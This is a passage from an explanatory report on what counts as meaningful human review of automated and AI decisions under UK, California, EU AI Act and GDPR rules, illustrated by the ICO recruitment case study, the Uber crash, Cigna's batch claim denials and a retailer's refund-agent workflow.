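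These rules may change. In October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their position on simplifying data protection law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

### Definitions in the UK and California

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, describing this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

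The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* distinguishes people who simply apply a system's output from people who can influence a decision before it applies and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In its case study, a recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made each one. A single process can therefore produce human decisions for some people and automated decisions for others.

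The ICO also doesn't count designing or configuring such a tool as human involvement, because that work comes long before any decision about a particular candidate. By the same reasoning, the manager who sets the retailer's €200 limit makes a decision about refunds in general but isn't involved in deciding any particular refund.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the UK's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Giving a fallback operator an Approve button would therefore satisfy this test, but not the ordinary one.

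The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in November. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

California's duties apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, human involvement requires a reviewer who:

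1. knows how to interpret and use the system's output;
2. analyses that output and any other relevant information; and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

A business that lacks even one of the three is using automated decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the definition as a carve-out from the new rules, which gives businesses a reason to claim that their reviewers qualify.

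### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates the system and the organisation using it, as well as individual decisions. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so they probably don't cover the refund agent.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into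 Force* (2026).

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they have. Neither article mentions time, although "support" could reasonably include it. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it for each decision.

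The table compares the four sets of rules, including guidance and court rulings where they fill gaps in the legal text.

| Rules | Information | Competence | Power to change the result | Proof that people use the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Necessary competence, training and support | They can disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | Organisations must keep logs, but have no explicit duty to show that overseers affect results |
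| GDPR | All relevant data | Competent to change the decision | Authorised to change it | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| UK | Enough to consider whether the output is appropriate | Competent to alter the decision | Authority and discretion before the decision applies | The ICO looks at what reviewers do in practice |
| California | The output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Authority to make or change the decision | Not part of the definition |

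All four largely overlap with the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The biggest difference concerns proof, the issue on which Uber lost.

### Who takes the blame

A person without real control can still take the blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the legal and moral blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

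In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings, and the company had cut the staff in each car from two to one. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US crash investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers.

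This driver might have prevented the death by looking at the road. But attention predictably fades when automation rarely fails, so a company that leaves one person to monitor it alone shares responsibility for the consequences. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning against overlooking the company's fault because the operator was also at fault.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. Evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, yet the promise of it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who use it.

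That criticism is stronger against rules that an organisation can satisfy by naming an overseer than against rules that a court or regulator enforces by examining what the overseer did. In the Amsterdam case, for example, the requirement for human involvement exposed a symbolic review instead of legitimising it. The flight simulation in which people briefly took back a task also suggests that poor performance in one job doesn't mean people would fail in a better-designed one.

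Green proposes that an agency, rather than simply removing people, should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review and approve that justification before the agency went ahead.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place. A private retailer has no equivalent of democratic approval, but it can test its reviewers with planted errors before relying on them and publish the results for the affected traders. It would have to repeat the test, because reviewers who perform well before launch may not do so a year later.

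### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported this in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), using internal company records. A program compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the denials for mismatched claims in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

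At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000.

Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said the program was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, covered common, low-cost procedures, and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they denied nobody care. Patients could still receive the bill, however, and while faster payment is a reason to approve valid claims automatically, it doesn't justify having a doctor sign refusals without reading them.

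Members of a US House committee asked Cigna for information in May 2023, and patients sued in California that July. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let others proceed, including a claim that Cigna had wrongly left decisions about medical necessity to the program when its insurance plans assigned them to a medical director. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. Since January 2025, a California law has required a qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, taking account of the patient's history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for each case.

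None of the four sets of rules in the table governed these refusals, but the refusals are a useful test of the definitions. The doctors had medical training and, at least formally, the power to refuse to sign. If they didn't open the files, they would fail California's requirement to analyse other relevant information, and the ICO would probably treat the refusals like the red candidates. The result under the AI Act is less certain, because a trained doctor with an override button could match much of its wording. It would depend on whether a regulator thought 1.2 seconds allowed "effective" oversight.

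Cigna's best defence is that some refusals may not need a doctor's judgement. If a plan clearly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who spends ten minutes reading the file will still refuse the claim. The honest course for such refusals is to call them automated, explain the rule and have doctors examine the claims that patients contest. The ICO gives employers much the same choice. But many people never appeal, so the insurer would also need to check a random sample of refusals against the full medical records.

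### Time, stopping, records and shared responsibility

The retailer can protect its reviewers' time by having the software enforce the limit of nine cases an hour and block bulk approvals unless the cases share one cause. A compulsory 30-second timer would be less useful, because a reviewer can wait it out without examining the case.

Reviewers also need to be able to stop the agent without being worse off. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the ICO as wanting reviewers to be confident "that they will not be penalised" for overriding a system.

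Penalising stops that turn out to be unnecessary would discourage good decisions. Suppose Ruiz sees a 20% chance that thieves are exploiting store credit and would take €3,000 in the next hour. Pausing store credit for that hour costs €300 in complaints and delays, but prevents an expected loss of €600. Ruiz should pause it, although four out of five such pauses will prove unnecessary. The retailer should charge the €300 to the department's budget and keep it out of Ruiz's appraisal. If Ruiz often stops the agent for weak reasons, the manager can offer training.

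Each record should show that a person decided by including the evidence the reviewer opened, the agent's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and a sentence explaining it. The trader may also need that explanation. Rijo describes a 2025 CJEU ruling that requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision.

Reviewers can come to write reasons as automatically as they click a button. If 200 records contain the same sentence, they are very weak evidence of review. In 2019 the ICO advised flagging reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Careful reviewers can show this by catching planted errors.

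The record should also include the reviewer's caseload, the staffing level and the names of those who set them. If the manager raises the limit from nine cases an hour to 12 and Ruiz misses a theft while working at that rate, the incident report should name the manager's decision as a cause. A reviewer who has eight cases an hour and the full file, but ignores an obvious warning, is still responsible for that mistake.

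### When an automated check does better

A duty to involve a person can conflict with the evidence on whether people or automated checks catch more errors. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. A law requiring a person to replace that check could let more dangerous commands through.

EU and UK rules rarely require a person to approve each output of an AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system, although it generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification. The UK allows most significant decisions to be automated if people can contest them. The conflict between legal requirements and accuracy is sharpest under the GDPR, because an organisation that doesn't qualify for one of the three exceptions needs meaningful human involvement even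 if its automated check is more accurate.

The retailer can keep the check and still have a person make the final decision on suspending a trader. But if reviewers reinstate fraudulent traders as readily as honest ones, the results will be worse than with the check alone. The retailer should therefore measure how well the check performs with and without a reviewer.

A company has to be careful about acting automatically before a person reviews the case. Freezing an account at its owner's request protects the owner, but automatically suspending a trader takes away their income before anyone has heard from them. Uber's fine covered temporary deactivations as well as permanent ones. Holding a single suspicious payment for a few hours while a reviewer calls the trader would do less harm, and may be less likely to count as a significant decision.

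The phone call can also produce information that neither the check nor the reviewer had. For example, two traders who share a bank account may look like one fraudster with two identities, but one of them may explain on the call that they are married.
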